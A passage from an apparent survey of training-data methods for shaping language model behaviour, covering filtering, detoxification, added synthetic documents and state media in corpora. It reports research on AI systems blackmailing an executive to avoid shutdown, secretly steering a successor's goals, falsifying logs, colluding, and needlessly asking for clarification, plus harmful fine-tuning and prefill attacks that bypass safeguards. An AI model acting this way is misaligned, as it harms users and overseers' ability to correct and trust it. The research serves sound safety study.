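| Conditional training | A label for a bad score, then the post word for word |
| Scattered warnings | The post word for word, with a warning marker at about one position in twenty |
| Rewriting with context | A conversation in which a new member asks about the reply, and a friend explains that the advice is right but the insult drives beginners away |
| Dataset detoxification | "Your chain is too long. Take out two links and it will shift properly." |
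| Safety reflection | The post word for word, then a short judgement that it is unsafe and why |

All five versions keep the repair advice. Three also keep the insult word for word, the conversation only describes it, and the detoxified version leaves no sign that anyone was rude. In practice, the classifiers used for the scattered warnings and the reflections detect harm, so they would probably not flag a mild insult about a bicycle chain.

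### Rewriting with context

Scattered warnings and rewriting with context both come from Maini and colleagues, who added their interventions one at a time. Each model received the same post-training on example answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and afterwards refused nearly all such requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which weakened the refusals even though the problems were harmless. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

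| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with the safest score | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten versions of milder problem text | 33.6% |
| The same plus dialogues that decline harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same plus educational pieces on why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| The same plus scattered warning markers | about 8% |

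Filtering alone made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. This agrees with Longpre and colleagues' findings on recognition, but the test measured compliance rather than recognition, and filtering had also removed a good deal of ordinary text from the training data. Part of the later improvement has a simpler explanation, which is that the dialogues show an assistant declining harmful requests, and declining them scores well on the test.

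The last step uses the model's ability to recognise unsafe text to steer what it writes. Because the warning marker appears only in unsafe text, the trained model gives it a higher probability when the text is turning unsafe. As the model writes, a search procedure keeps several possible continuations, checks how probable the marker is as the next token after each, and drops the half where it is most probable. When the team introduced the marker only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, nearly four times as many as when the marker was present from the start of training.

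Other groups got less encouraging results from the same models. In tests for *Deep Ignorance*, variants trained on filtered text did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than those trained on unfiltered text, and prompts containing examples of the unwanted behaviour could still bypass the filtered variants' safeguards.

### Rewriting only the offensive part

Maini and colleagues' rewriting turns a page into a different kind of text, whereas Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, try to keep each sentence's meaning and remove only what is offensive. They instruct a language model to rewrite the sentence and run it alongside a small model they trained on hate speech. At each token, a program compares the two models' predictions and lowers the scores of the tokens that the hate-speech model favours most strongly. It lowers them further where the two predictions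 differ more.

The program produces several rewrites of each sentence and picks the one with the highest value of

score = λ (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) similarity

where similarity measures how close the rewrite is in meaning to the original. With λ at 0.5, a rewrite with toxicity 0.05 and similarity 0.80 scores 0.875. It beats a more faithful one with toxicity 0.30 and similarity 0.95, which scores 0.825.

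The researchers then trained existing models further on the rewritten text. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 54% to 18% for GPT2-XL, an older model, and from 59% to 16% for LLaMA2-7B. Using a second model in the rewriting mattered a great deal, since rewriting by instruction alone lowered GPT2-XL's figure only to 48%.

The improvement came with duller writing. GPT2-XL's output had about half as many distinct word pairs for its length as before, and LLaMA2-7B's text became much less fluent by an automatic measure. Scores on exam questions fell by one to two points. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can weaken sarcasm, emotional force and tone, the same loss Harlan warned of when a state bans particular words. They did not pretrain a model on rewritten text, so their results show only that such text can correct a model that has already learned abusive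 language. How well a model would recognise abuse if it were trained only on the cleaned versions remains untested.

### Training a model to stop and judge

The newest of these methods adds safety judgements to the training text itself. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a program to split each document into pieces of up to about 100 words and insert a short judgement after each piece, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm. After an unsafe judgement, the program also inserted an end-of-text token so that the model would learn to stop there. The researchers call this Safety Reflection Pretraining. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in this format and used the same format in post-training.

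A model trained on the judgements during pretraining identified 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for a model trained on them only in post-training. It also raised more false alarms, as 94.9% of its "unsafe" verdicts were correct, compared with 97.8% for the other model. In this comparison, practice in pretraining directly improved recognition, although the underlying corpus, FineWeb-Edu, was already filtered.

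The model also resisted attacks better, including ones in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer. Even after starting an unsafe answer, it could judge what it had written and stop. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it complied with 7% of harmful requests, while an ordinary model and the one from Maini and colleagues complied with more than 75%.

That protection depends on the developer's control of the model. The researchers mixed a few examples of the original post-training data into the attacker's fine-tuning, then prompted the model to begin each answer with a judgement. Without these two measures, compliance rose from 7% to 79.5%. Nobody can enforce either measure once a model is free to download. Li, Tang and colleagues call this an open problem.

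### When ignorance is the aim

A developer may want a model to have no representation at all of dangerous technical knowledge. Nobody is much worse off if a model cannot explain how to make a biological weapon. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether filtering can produce that kind of ignorance, using biology questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. A milder version had a classifier check the flagged midtraining documents and removed only 5%. Running the filters with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

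The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged each possible answer on its own, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The models still did poorly after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. This is not a lot of training in absolute terms, but an attacker would need good text to train on, and the documents and questions used in these tests had cost more than $200,000 to make.

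Filtering did not stop models from doing well when a prompt included a passage with the answer. A safeguard added in post-training prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The researchers also tried teaching a model false biology, expecting it to strengthen the effect of filtering. It did not help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject.

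A document on a permitted subject may contain a few dangerous sentences, but a document-level filter has to keep or drop the whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping closely related knowledge of biology. In one version, they left the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train it to predict them. In the other, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

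After training with placeholders, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents filtered instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and equally well in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, though the researchers warn that much larger models might learn from the few passages the filter misses.

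These models are also relevant to the worry that a model cannot refuse what it does not recognise. Rathi and Radford trained them to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. A model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

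Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only has to detect that a question contains words it never learned to predict. Abuse lacks this signal because it mostly consists of ordinary words that are abusive in context. This would explain why filtering harmed recognition in Longpre and colleagues' study but not in Rathi and Radford's. However, the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse one and discuss the other.

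Filtering can also fail when a model can infer the missing knowledge from what remains. Li, Tang and colleagues built an artificial world of invented drugs and effects, in which a training statement could either describe what a drug does or name a drug that causes a given effect. Statements of the second kind counted as unsafe if the effect was harmful. A small model that had never seen the unsafe statements could still produce them, because it had learned the same facts from descriptions of what each drug does. It did so in 31% of attempts when an attacker supplied the start of the answer, and in 43% after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated the problem, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. The researchers designed this world to expose the weakness, so the percentages are weak evidence about real corpora, but many real facts can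 also be stated in both directions.

### Manners and know-how

*Deep Ignorance* proposes a distinction that fits most of these results. Knowledge of a hazardous procedure is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so removing them can keep a model from learning it. A tendency, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request, needs no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. This is a hypothesis, and no one has tested both kinds of removal in the same models. As a working rule, removing material can work for hazardous know-how, but for manners and attitudes it is often better to show the model bad examples with context.

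The rule for manners depends on somebody correcting the model or controlling how people use it. The 4chan model was the most toxic until the researchers steered it, so a developer who releases a base model for anyone to use has a stronger reason to filter. Context also doesn't guarantee better results than filtering. In the BabyLM comparison, removing toxic sentences reduced stereotyping more than rewording them did.

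The main exception to filtering out know-how is knowledge that many people need. Medicine was a convenient test subject for Rathi and Radford, but a public assistant that gives confident nonsense about dry lips, as one of their models did, would also be dangerous. They suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a version with the knowledge restored. They also expect their results to extend to filtering text about misbehaving AI, but they did not test this.

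The meaning of an obscure slur or an extremist group's coded phrase is precise knowledge found in few documents, so by the reasoning of *Deep Ignorance*, a filter could keep a model from learning it. The model would then be unlikely to use the term, but it would also be useless to a moderator trying to find it. Training the model on a page that explains what the term means and who uses it would serve the moderator better than training it on the original posts or filtering out every mention.

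## Adding text that shows the intended values

Developers can leave a corpus as it is and add text that shows the conduct they want, so that examples of it become more frequent. In the printer example, 55 of 500 forum posts (11%) continued with a swear word. If a curator adds 500 forum posts in which people complain about printers without swearing, the rate falls to 5.5%, and the model can still learn from the 55 posts with swearing. The new text has to match the setting, though, because adding polite office emails would leave the rate in forum posts at 11%.

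Reweighting can have the same effect if enough suitable text already exists. When it doesn't, somebody has to write it.

### Eighty questions and answers

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) describes an early OpenAI project of this kind that used very little text. The researchers added the text by fine-tuning GPT-3 after pretraining. Later projects added such text earlier in training.

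They first chose eight sensitive categories: violence, health, human characteristics and behaviour, injustice, politics, relationships, sexual activity and terrorism. For each, they wrote down the position they wanted the model to take. On health, for example, it should not diagnose anyone and should oppose presenting non-conventional medicine as a scientific alternative to treatment. On politics, it should be nonpartisan except where human rights, the law or democratic processes are at stake.

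Next they wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, including why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten targeted categories in which the model had done badly. A professional writer answered each question in 40 to 340 words, and the researchers checked the answers against their positions. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the 80 question-answer pairs.

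Any well-written text might improve a model's answers, so Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned other copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia as a control. They tested all the models on 40 new questions, of which 34 had no close counterpart among the 80. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model produced it.

The models trained on the 80 answers got significantly higher ratings than the original and control models, and the improvement was greatest in the largest models. Their toxicity scores were also lower, with the control models in between. The training caused little loss of ability. On 18 tests, mostly of arithmetic and word puzzles, the largest model scored within 1% of the original on twelve, within 2% on five and within 3% on one.

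Retraining on the 80 answers replaced some old biases with new ones that the answers weren't meant to teach. The researchers had the models complete phrases such as "She was very" hundreds of times and noted the most common descriptive words. For women, the original models' top words included "Mom", "Breasts" and a slur. The retrained models produced "Independent", but also "Tomboy". For Jewish people, the original models' words included "Monkeys" and "Holocaust", while the retrained models produced "Intelligence", which is also a stereotype. Some of the smaller retrained models still associated Muslims with terrorism.

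One of the ten targeted questions asks what makes a person beautiful. The answer begins, "The attractiveness of a person is a highly subjective measure." It then explains that some people care most about facial features, others about personality or body shape. The researchers wrote that the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective.

The answer states a value that some people reject, because they believe that beauty is objective or that their own culture's standard is the right one. Adding the answer does not remove their view from the training data. GPT-3 had already learned about beauty from its corpus, and 80 short answers are a tiny amount of text beside it. But the fine-tuning was meant to change which view the model gives when someone asks, and it did. The other view has been lost only if the model can no longer explain it on request. The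 ratings didn't test this, since they measured only how well answers matched the intended position.

Solaiman and Dennison write that they formed their positions "from a U.S. lens", influenced by American law and industry, and that no single entity should decide how models ought to behave everywhere. They did not think silence would solve this, because "lack of a position is still a position". They suspect that the fine-tuning worked by drawing on similar text in GPT-3's pretraining data. If so, the method could teach a model nearly any position, as they acknowledge, but it might work badly for cultures that the pretraining data barely covers.

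### Stories about well-behaved AI systems

The persona explanation holds that a model predicts how a given kind of speaker will behave. If so, an assistant's behaviour may depend partly on the text about AI systems in its training data, since developers usually tell an assistant that it is an AI. Much of that text is about machines that deceive or attack people. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the idea that training on such text makes a model more likely to behave that way.

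Tice and colleagues designed their experiment to test this idea. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write the 4,174 test questions, based on essays, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the system's own goals.

For one corpus, the researchers used a blocklist to remove text about AI and unflattering text about other intelligent non-humans. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. For two others, they kept all the data and added about 1% new text. Language models wrote this text as research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film plots, with about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question used. The AI systems in these documents chose the harmful action in one corpus and the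 acceptable one in the other. The well-behaved systems often considered the harmful action first and explained why they rejected it.

The table shows how often each base model chose the harmful action. The researchers wrote no documents for the textbook questions, to see whether any effect would carry over to those questions.

| Corpus | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
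| Unaltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI systems added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI systems added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, so ordinary writing about AI seems to make models choose worse. Adding good examples helped far more, even with all of that writing left in. Doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had seen hardly any examples of an AI system in a serious dilemma, whereas the added documents showed what to do in one.

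The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker. They raised the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 51% on the matching questions and did not raise it on the others. A model that chose at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so both rates are close to chance.

Post-training left most of this benefit intact but slightly raised the rate for the model trained on good examples. The researchers attribute this to their post-training data, which dealt with toxicity and dangerous requests but not with deception or the pursuit of power.

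With the added text, the average score on seven tests of ability fell from 49% to 45%. Most of the loss came from easy science questions, where scores fell from 85% to 74%, and everyday physical reasoning, where they fell from 66% to 55%. Tice and colleagues call the overall loss minimal, which understates the drop on those two tests. But they could train each model only once, so some of the loss may be chance. The added text also did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

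### A larger model with more post-training

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a similar experiment on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI systems, or about 340 million tokens. They trained a second copy on as many documents about badly behaved systems, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, which included reinforcement learning. The researchers left out safety training because it might have hidden the documents' effect.

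On the questions from the earlier study, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. But all three models did well, and the gaps between them were smaller than in the earlier study. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The researchers also used chat tests that were less like the documents. One drew on real ChatGPT conversations likely to lead to deception, and another gave the model a strong reason to blackmail someone. On most of these tests, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples scored similarly. Both did at least as well as the model that had skipped the stage. On a test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples.

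In the agent tests, a model could cheat on impossible coding tasks, falsify logs or collude with other models. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly. In both the chat and the agent tests, further reinforcement learning had more effect than the choice of documents.

OpenAI has no firm explanation for why bad examples sometimes helped. Any text about AI misbehaviour, whether it sets a good or bad example, may make the subject more prominent in the model, so the model learns good conduct from fewer examples later. This would fit the finding that some 4chan text made toxic behaviour easier to correct.

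### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic got better results with different text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to correct a fault in the Claude 4 models. In a fictional test, Claude works for a company and learns from its email that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude sometimes used the affair to blackmail the executive.

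The researchers concluded that safety training, which then consisted mostly of ordinary chats, had not covered situations in which the model acts on its own. In those situations, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave in dramatic stories. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This supports the explanation, since a different name would make the trained character less relevant.

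They then trained a base model on two kinds of machine-written documents. Some discussed Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Others were short stories that showed AI systems acting well and narrated their reasoning. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and the stories did not target blackmail. After some general chat training, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents.

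Training the model on examples of good behavior reduced misconduct more when the examples included its ethical reasons. Researchers collected about 10,000 conversations in which the model resisted temptations similar to those in three misconduct tests. Training on these conversations lowered the average misconduct rate on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers regenerated the conversations so that the model also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more of this text.

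The researchers also tried conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Three million tokens of these had the same effect as 85 million tokens in which the model itself resisted temptation, and the model trained on advice did better on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude had rewritten each one to fit the constitution more closely, and when the researchers skipped that step, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%.

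The conversations are post-training data, so only the constitution documents and stories are comparable to what Tice and colleagues added. But the documents' effect lasted through later reinforcement learning, in contrast to OpenAI's result. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may depend on details of Anthropic's training and that their tests cover only certain kinds of misconduct.

### What could explain the different results

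The studies partly agree where they used the same test, since OpenAI also found that good examples improved answers to the questions the documents were based on. They disagree mostly about how far the effect spreads. The textbook questions in the earlier study came from a new source but had the same two-option format and much the same subject matter, so an effect carries over to them more easily than to a long coding task. The larger model also had less room to improve, because it did well on the questions even without extra documents.

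OpenAI raises another possibility, the amount of text. But Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from about 500 million tokens added late in training, not many more than OpenAI's 340 million. The text's share of the training data may matter more than the number of tokens, since a commercial model's pretraining corpus is probably many times larger than the one Tice and colleagues used.

Later training probably explains more of the difference. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines its effect in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter that shares work fairly or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter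 and the price led to the same choice.

When the charter later favored the more expensive crew, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. The examples had not shown whether the charter or the lower price should decide, so the model had learned this from the documents, which totaled about 190 million tokens. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the clerk chose the cheaper crew against the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

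The loss may explain why so few examples could outweigh so much text. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so they didn't push the model towards either. Only the 164 fit one motive better than the other, and they all favoured the cheaper crew. Planted documents with a trigger phrase worked similarly, because nothing else in the corpus contradicted them.

The type of later training also mattered. In versions of a smaller model that answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after training on example answers, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning. Versions that did reason often considered ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

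OpenAI's post-training rewarded correct mathematics and code, and nothing in it called for the conduct in the documents. Anthropic's reinforcement learning used settings meant to make the model harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the constitution. This difference may explain why the effect lasted in Anthropic's model and faded in OpenAI's, though no one has compared the two procedures on the same model. If so, added text strengthens good post-training but cannot replace it. Baines and colleagues reach a similar view, but note that they trained most of their models only once and that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones they used.

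They also tested whether models can learn rules from documents when later examples don't show them, by leaving two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning. The documents raised compliance with these two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed the clauses in action with general descriptions of them. In a second invented setting, a fictional version of the programming language Python, fine-tuning on some of the rules made models less likely to follow the others.

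This is a problem for the more ambitious hopes for added text, because no developer can write an example for every situation. The effects of Kutasov and colleagues' stories did carry over to situations the stories had not described. Perhaps general habits such as honesty spread more easily than arbitrary rules about crews, which are unrelated to anything else a model has learned.

### When to add the text

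A developer who can add good text at the end of pretraining doesn't have to train a new model from the start. Tice and colleagues tried this by adding documents only in the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, that model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time. A model that received such documents throughout base-model training, with about ten times as much added text, did so 13.2% of the time after the same post-training.

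In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point more systematically. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using the rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and warning markers from *Safety Pretraining*. They introduced this material at the start of training, after 20%, after 60%, or not at all. Until then, they trained the models only on text that a classifier had rated safe.

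With ordinary text generation, the base models were safest when the additions began 20% or 60% of the way through training, and least safe without any. With the search procedure that uses the warning markers to avoid unsafe continuations, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because a model needs long practice with the markers before it can reliably predict when one is due. Starting early did not reduce the models' general abilities, and it made them less likely to refuse harmless requests. However, a later start also meant less added text, so the experiment did not separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

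In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) kept the amount of added text fixed. They took six copies of a one-billion-parameter Olmo model that had trained on 49 billion tokens, and trained each on 500 million more tokens of a single kind, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text included harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All six copies then trained on the same example answers, which included refusals.

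At that point, a developer testing the copies would have seen no reason to prefer one, because their refusal rates and general abilities were within about one percentage point of each other. The copies were then trained on pairs of better and worse answers chosen for general helpfulness, which reduces refusals as a side effect. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32 percentage points for the copy that had ended its pretraining on web pages, and by 24 for the one that had ended on safety text. A similar gap appeared after reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task.

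The protection disappeared when safety text came first and web text last. It also didn't help to end with general writing about values, such as published rules for models, essays on alignment and surveys of what people want from AI. Lu and colleagues also found that the protection shrank almost to nothing when the final 500 million tokens followed about four trillion others. This supports the suspicion that OpenAI's documents made up too small a share, and it means a large model might need a great deal of added text.

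### How far the lessons carry

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, an informal 2026 report, describes training Gemini 3 Flash on machine-written forum threads, emails and papers about a Gemini with certain good traits. The documents improved results on most of the tests, which included resisting pressure to confirm a user's delusions. But the team first spent many weeks without success, and some early attempts badly damaged the model's abilities. Early models could list the intended traits well before they reliably showed them in conversation.

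The team also found that examples that are reasonable individually can together teach a model something absurd. To show good judgement about when to act, they wrote conversations in which the model asked for clarification of a vague request. The trained model then asked for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?", because the dataset had too few examples of clear questions answered immediately. The team now has a language model search each new dataset for patterns that recur too often, which a person reading one example at a time would miss.

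Anthropic's view has become more guarded since May. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which some training carried over well and some did not. But it comes from a team that studies why the company's newest models misbehave, so it is a reason not to treat the drop in blackmail as typical.

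### Is added text propaganda?

People who object to filtering might object to this method too. A government can make its view dominant without banning others if it publishes enough material supporting its own, and Weissbord and McGreal listed buying books that favour one ideology as a way to manipulate a library. Billions of tokens of invented news stories about AI systems doing the right thing could look like public relations material.

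Adding text removes no documents, but it changes their proportions. Suppose a corpus has a billion pages, of which 5,000 argue for military conscription and 5,000 against. Enlarging it by just 1% would add ten million pages. If they all favoured conscription, only 0.05% of the pages on the subject would argue against it. A model might still reproduce the opposing arguments when a prompt clearly came from an opponent, but otherwise it would nearly always favour conscription. Outnumbering a view this heavily can suppress it as effectively as deleting it, and would count as censorship under the earlier definition if the developer's purpose is to keep the view from users.

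The 1% figure in Tice and colleagues' experiment should therefore not reassure anyone by itself. Their additions are easier to defend because the documents show an AI system declining to deceive its developers or seize power, and few people think an assistant should do otherwise. A model can learn this conduct and still explain every side of the conscription debate.

The line between conduct and viewpoint is not always clear. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on added documents about compassion to make it more considerate of animals. Nearly everyone opposes cruelty, but people disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat. If a document shows an assistant mentioning the suffering of hens whenever someone asks for an omelette recipe, it takes a position in that dispute, even if its tone is kind.

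If millions of documents depict AI systems behaving well, a model may also learn that AI systems generally do behave well. That claim is disputed, and AI companies would like the public to believe it. Tice and colleagues tested what a model chose to do, but not what it tells people about the risks of AI. A developer who adds such text should check both.

The charge of propaganda also involves deception, since propaganda often hides where it comes from. A forum post, *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (2026), argues that invented documents deceive the model. A capable model might recognise them as fabricated and settle on the persona of a rebel whose makers lied to it. The author calls this speculative, and critics in the comments pointed out that there is no evidence for it. One proposed telling the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for, and cited a 2025 study in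 which the stated reliability of a document's source made little difference to how well models absorbed it. Honest labels might therefore not reduce what the model learns from the stories. The author supported the idea but doubted that results from small sets of documents would hold for billions of tokens.

Developers owe honesty to users more than to models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude and says that it plays a crucial part in training. Because Anthropic published it, anyone can read the standard and object to it. But readers can't tell from a published standard whether the added documents promote anything else. Tice and colleagues released their documents as well, so others can check what they promote.

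Drawing on more sources would also weaken the charge. *Positive Alignment* (2026) recommends upsampling ethical writing from many cultures, so that the corpus doesn't mainly reflect "the median view of AI researchers in San Francisco", though somebody still has to choose the cultures and the texts. Developers also have a practical reason to avoid crude praise. Google DeepMind's team lists "propaganda" among the faults it removes from generated documents, meaning corporate language about how good the model is, with too little to support it.

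The charge of propaganda would be true of a developer who added text for one side of a real dispute, added so much that the model stopped presenting the other side fairly, and hid this from the public. If the developer keeps and publishes records of what it added, readers can check the first and third conditions. Anyone with access to the model before and after the addition can test the second by asking both versions to make the best case for the view that the added text opposes. For PALMS, that would mean asking the original and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to argue that beauty is objective, and comparing their answers.

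## Political viewpoints: propaganda filters and government rules

Governments also add text to training corpora by publishing it. State news agencies put out millions of free articles, other websites copy them, and crawlers collect the originals and the copies. A developer who doesn't adjust the mix of web text therefore accepts whatever balance of political opinion governments have created, partly by punishing people who write the opposite.

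### State media in the corpus

In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced official Chinese text from newspapers into training data and looked for its effects in models' answers. They began with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Most were newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping, China's leader. The researchers call these articles "state-coordinated media" rather than "propaganda", because people sometimes use the word "propaganda" to attack media they oppose.

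Long passages from these articles appeared in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, of the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus. That is about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a blocklist of official sites would have missed most of them.

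To test the effect on a model, the researchers continued pretraining three copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta originally trained on little Chinese, using Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media with the same topics and dates, and the third on a random sample of other CulturaX documents. They then gave all three the same post-training in English, asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China, and compared the answers with those of the original model.

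After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had the same effect, but more weakly. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy, while the copy trained on the random sample still described it as autocratic. The change was smaller in languages other than Chinese.

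This experiment gave the model a concentrated batch of one kind of text at the end of training, so it probably exaggerates the effect the same articles have in a large mixture of training data. Commercial models nevertheless show the expected pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, with the answers translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time.

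Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government, compared with their answers in English. This is a correlation, and the researchers stress that none of their six studies is decisive on its own. The models they tested are also old. Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models complete distinctive phrases from state media substantially more often, although newer models may simply memorise more text of every kind.

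Censorship also leaves gaps in what a crawler can find. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) compared Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, with Baidu Baike, a larger encyclopedia that operates under Chinese censorship. Language software trained on each picked up different political associations. The study suggests that the only conceivable unbiased corpus here is one that doesn't automatically exclude any idea. Curators can't produce that corpus by filtering, because filtering can't restore what people were afraid to write.

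*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) extends the count beyond China. The researchers searched two public corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, for the web addresses of state media outlets and extracted 118 million articles in 114 languages. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they also used a database that rates how much the government controls each outlet.

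Among state media pages in English, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. It jumped in 2016 because controlled outlets supplied more pages. It rose steeply again from late 2024, mainly because independent publishers blocked web crawlers, and their pages disappeared from the crawls much faster than those of controlled outlets. This later shift happened without any AI developer choosing to favor either group.

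State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, and the 93% figure depends partly on which year's ratings are used. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 the database reclassified the US government's international broadcasters, including Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, as controlled. By these labels, the United States accounts for more controlled pages in English (about 9.2 million) than Russia (8.3 million). With the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

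State media supply a larger share of pages in languages with little text online. They supplied 17.8% of pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, and controlled outlets produced nearly 60% of the state media pages in each language. In Norwegian Nynorsk, state media supplied 7.7% of pages, but all of these came from independent broadcasters.

People can also plant political text on websites they do not own. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with public comments, a recent web crawl and the kind of filters used for Olmo 3. It estimates that planted comments could reach the finished corpus through about 0.13% of crawled pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus. In small test models, comments favouring one company over another shifted the models' preferences. Ordinary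 post-training removed most of this effect, especially in the larger models.

### TildeOpen: removing subjects from one language

The Latvian company Tilde tried to keep Russian state propaganda out of its corpus by removing certain subjects entirely from its Russian text. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 30 billion parameters, trained on two trillion tokens in 34 European languages. The company mainly wanted to better serve smaller languages such as Latvian and Estonian, but Russian was among the 17 languages that the model was meant to handle equally well.

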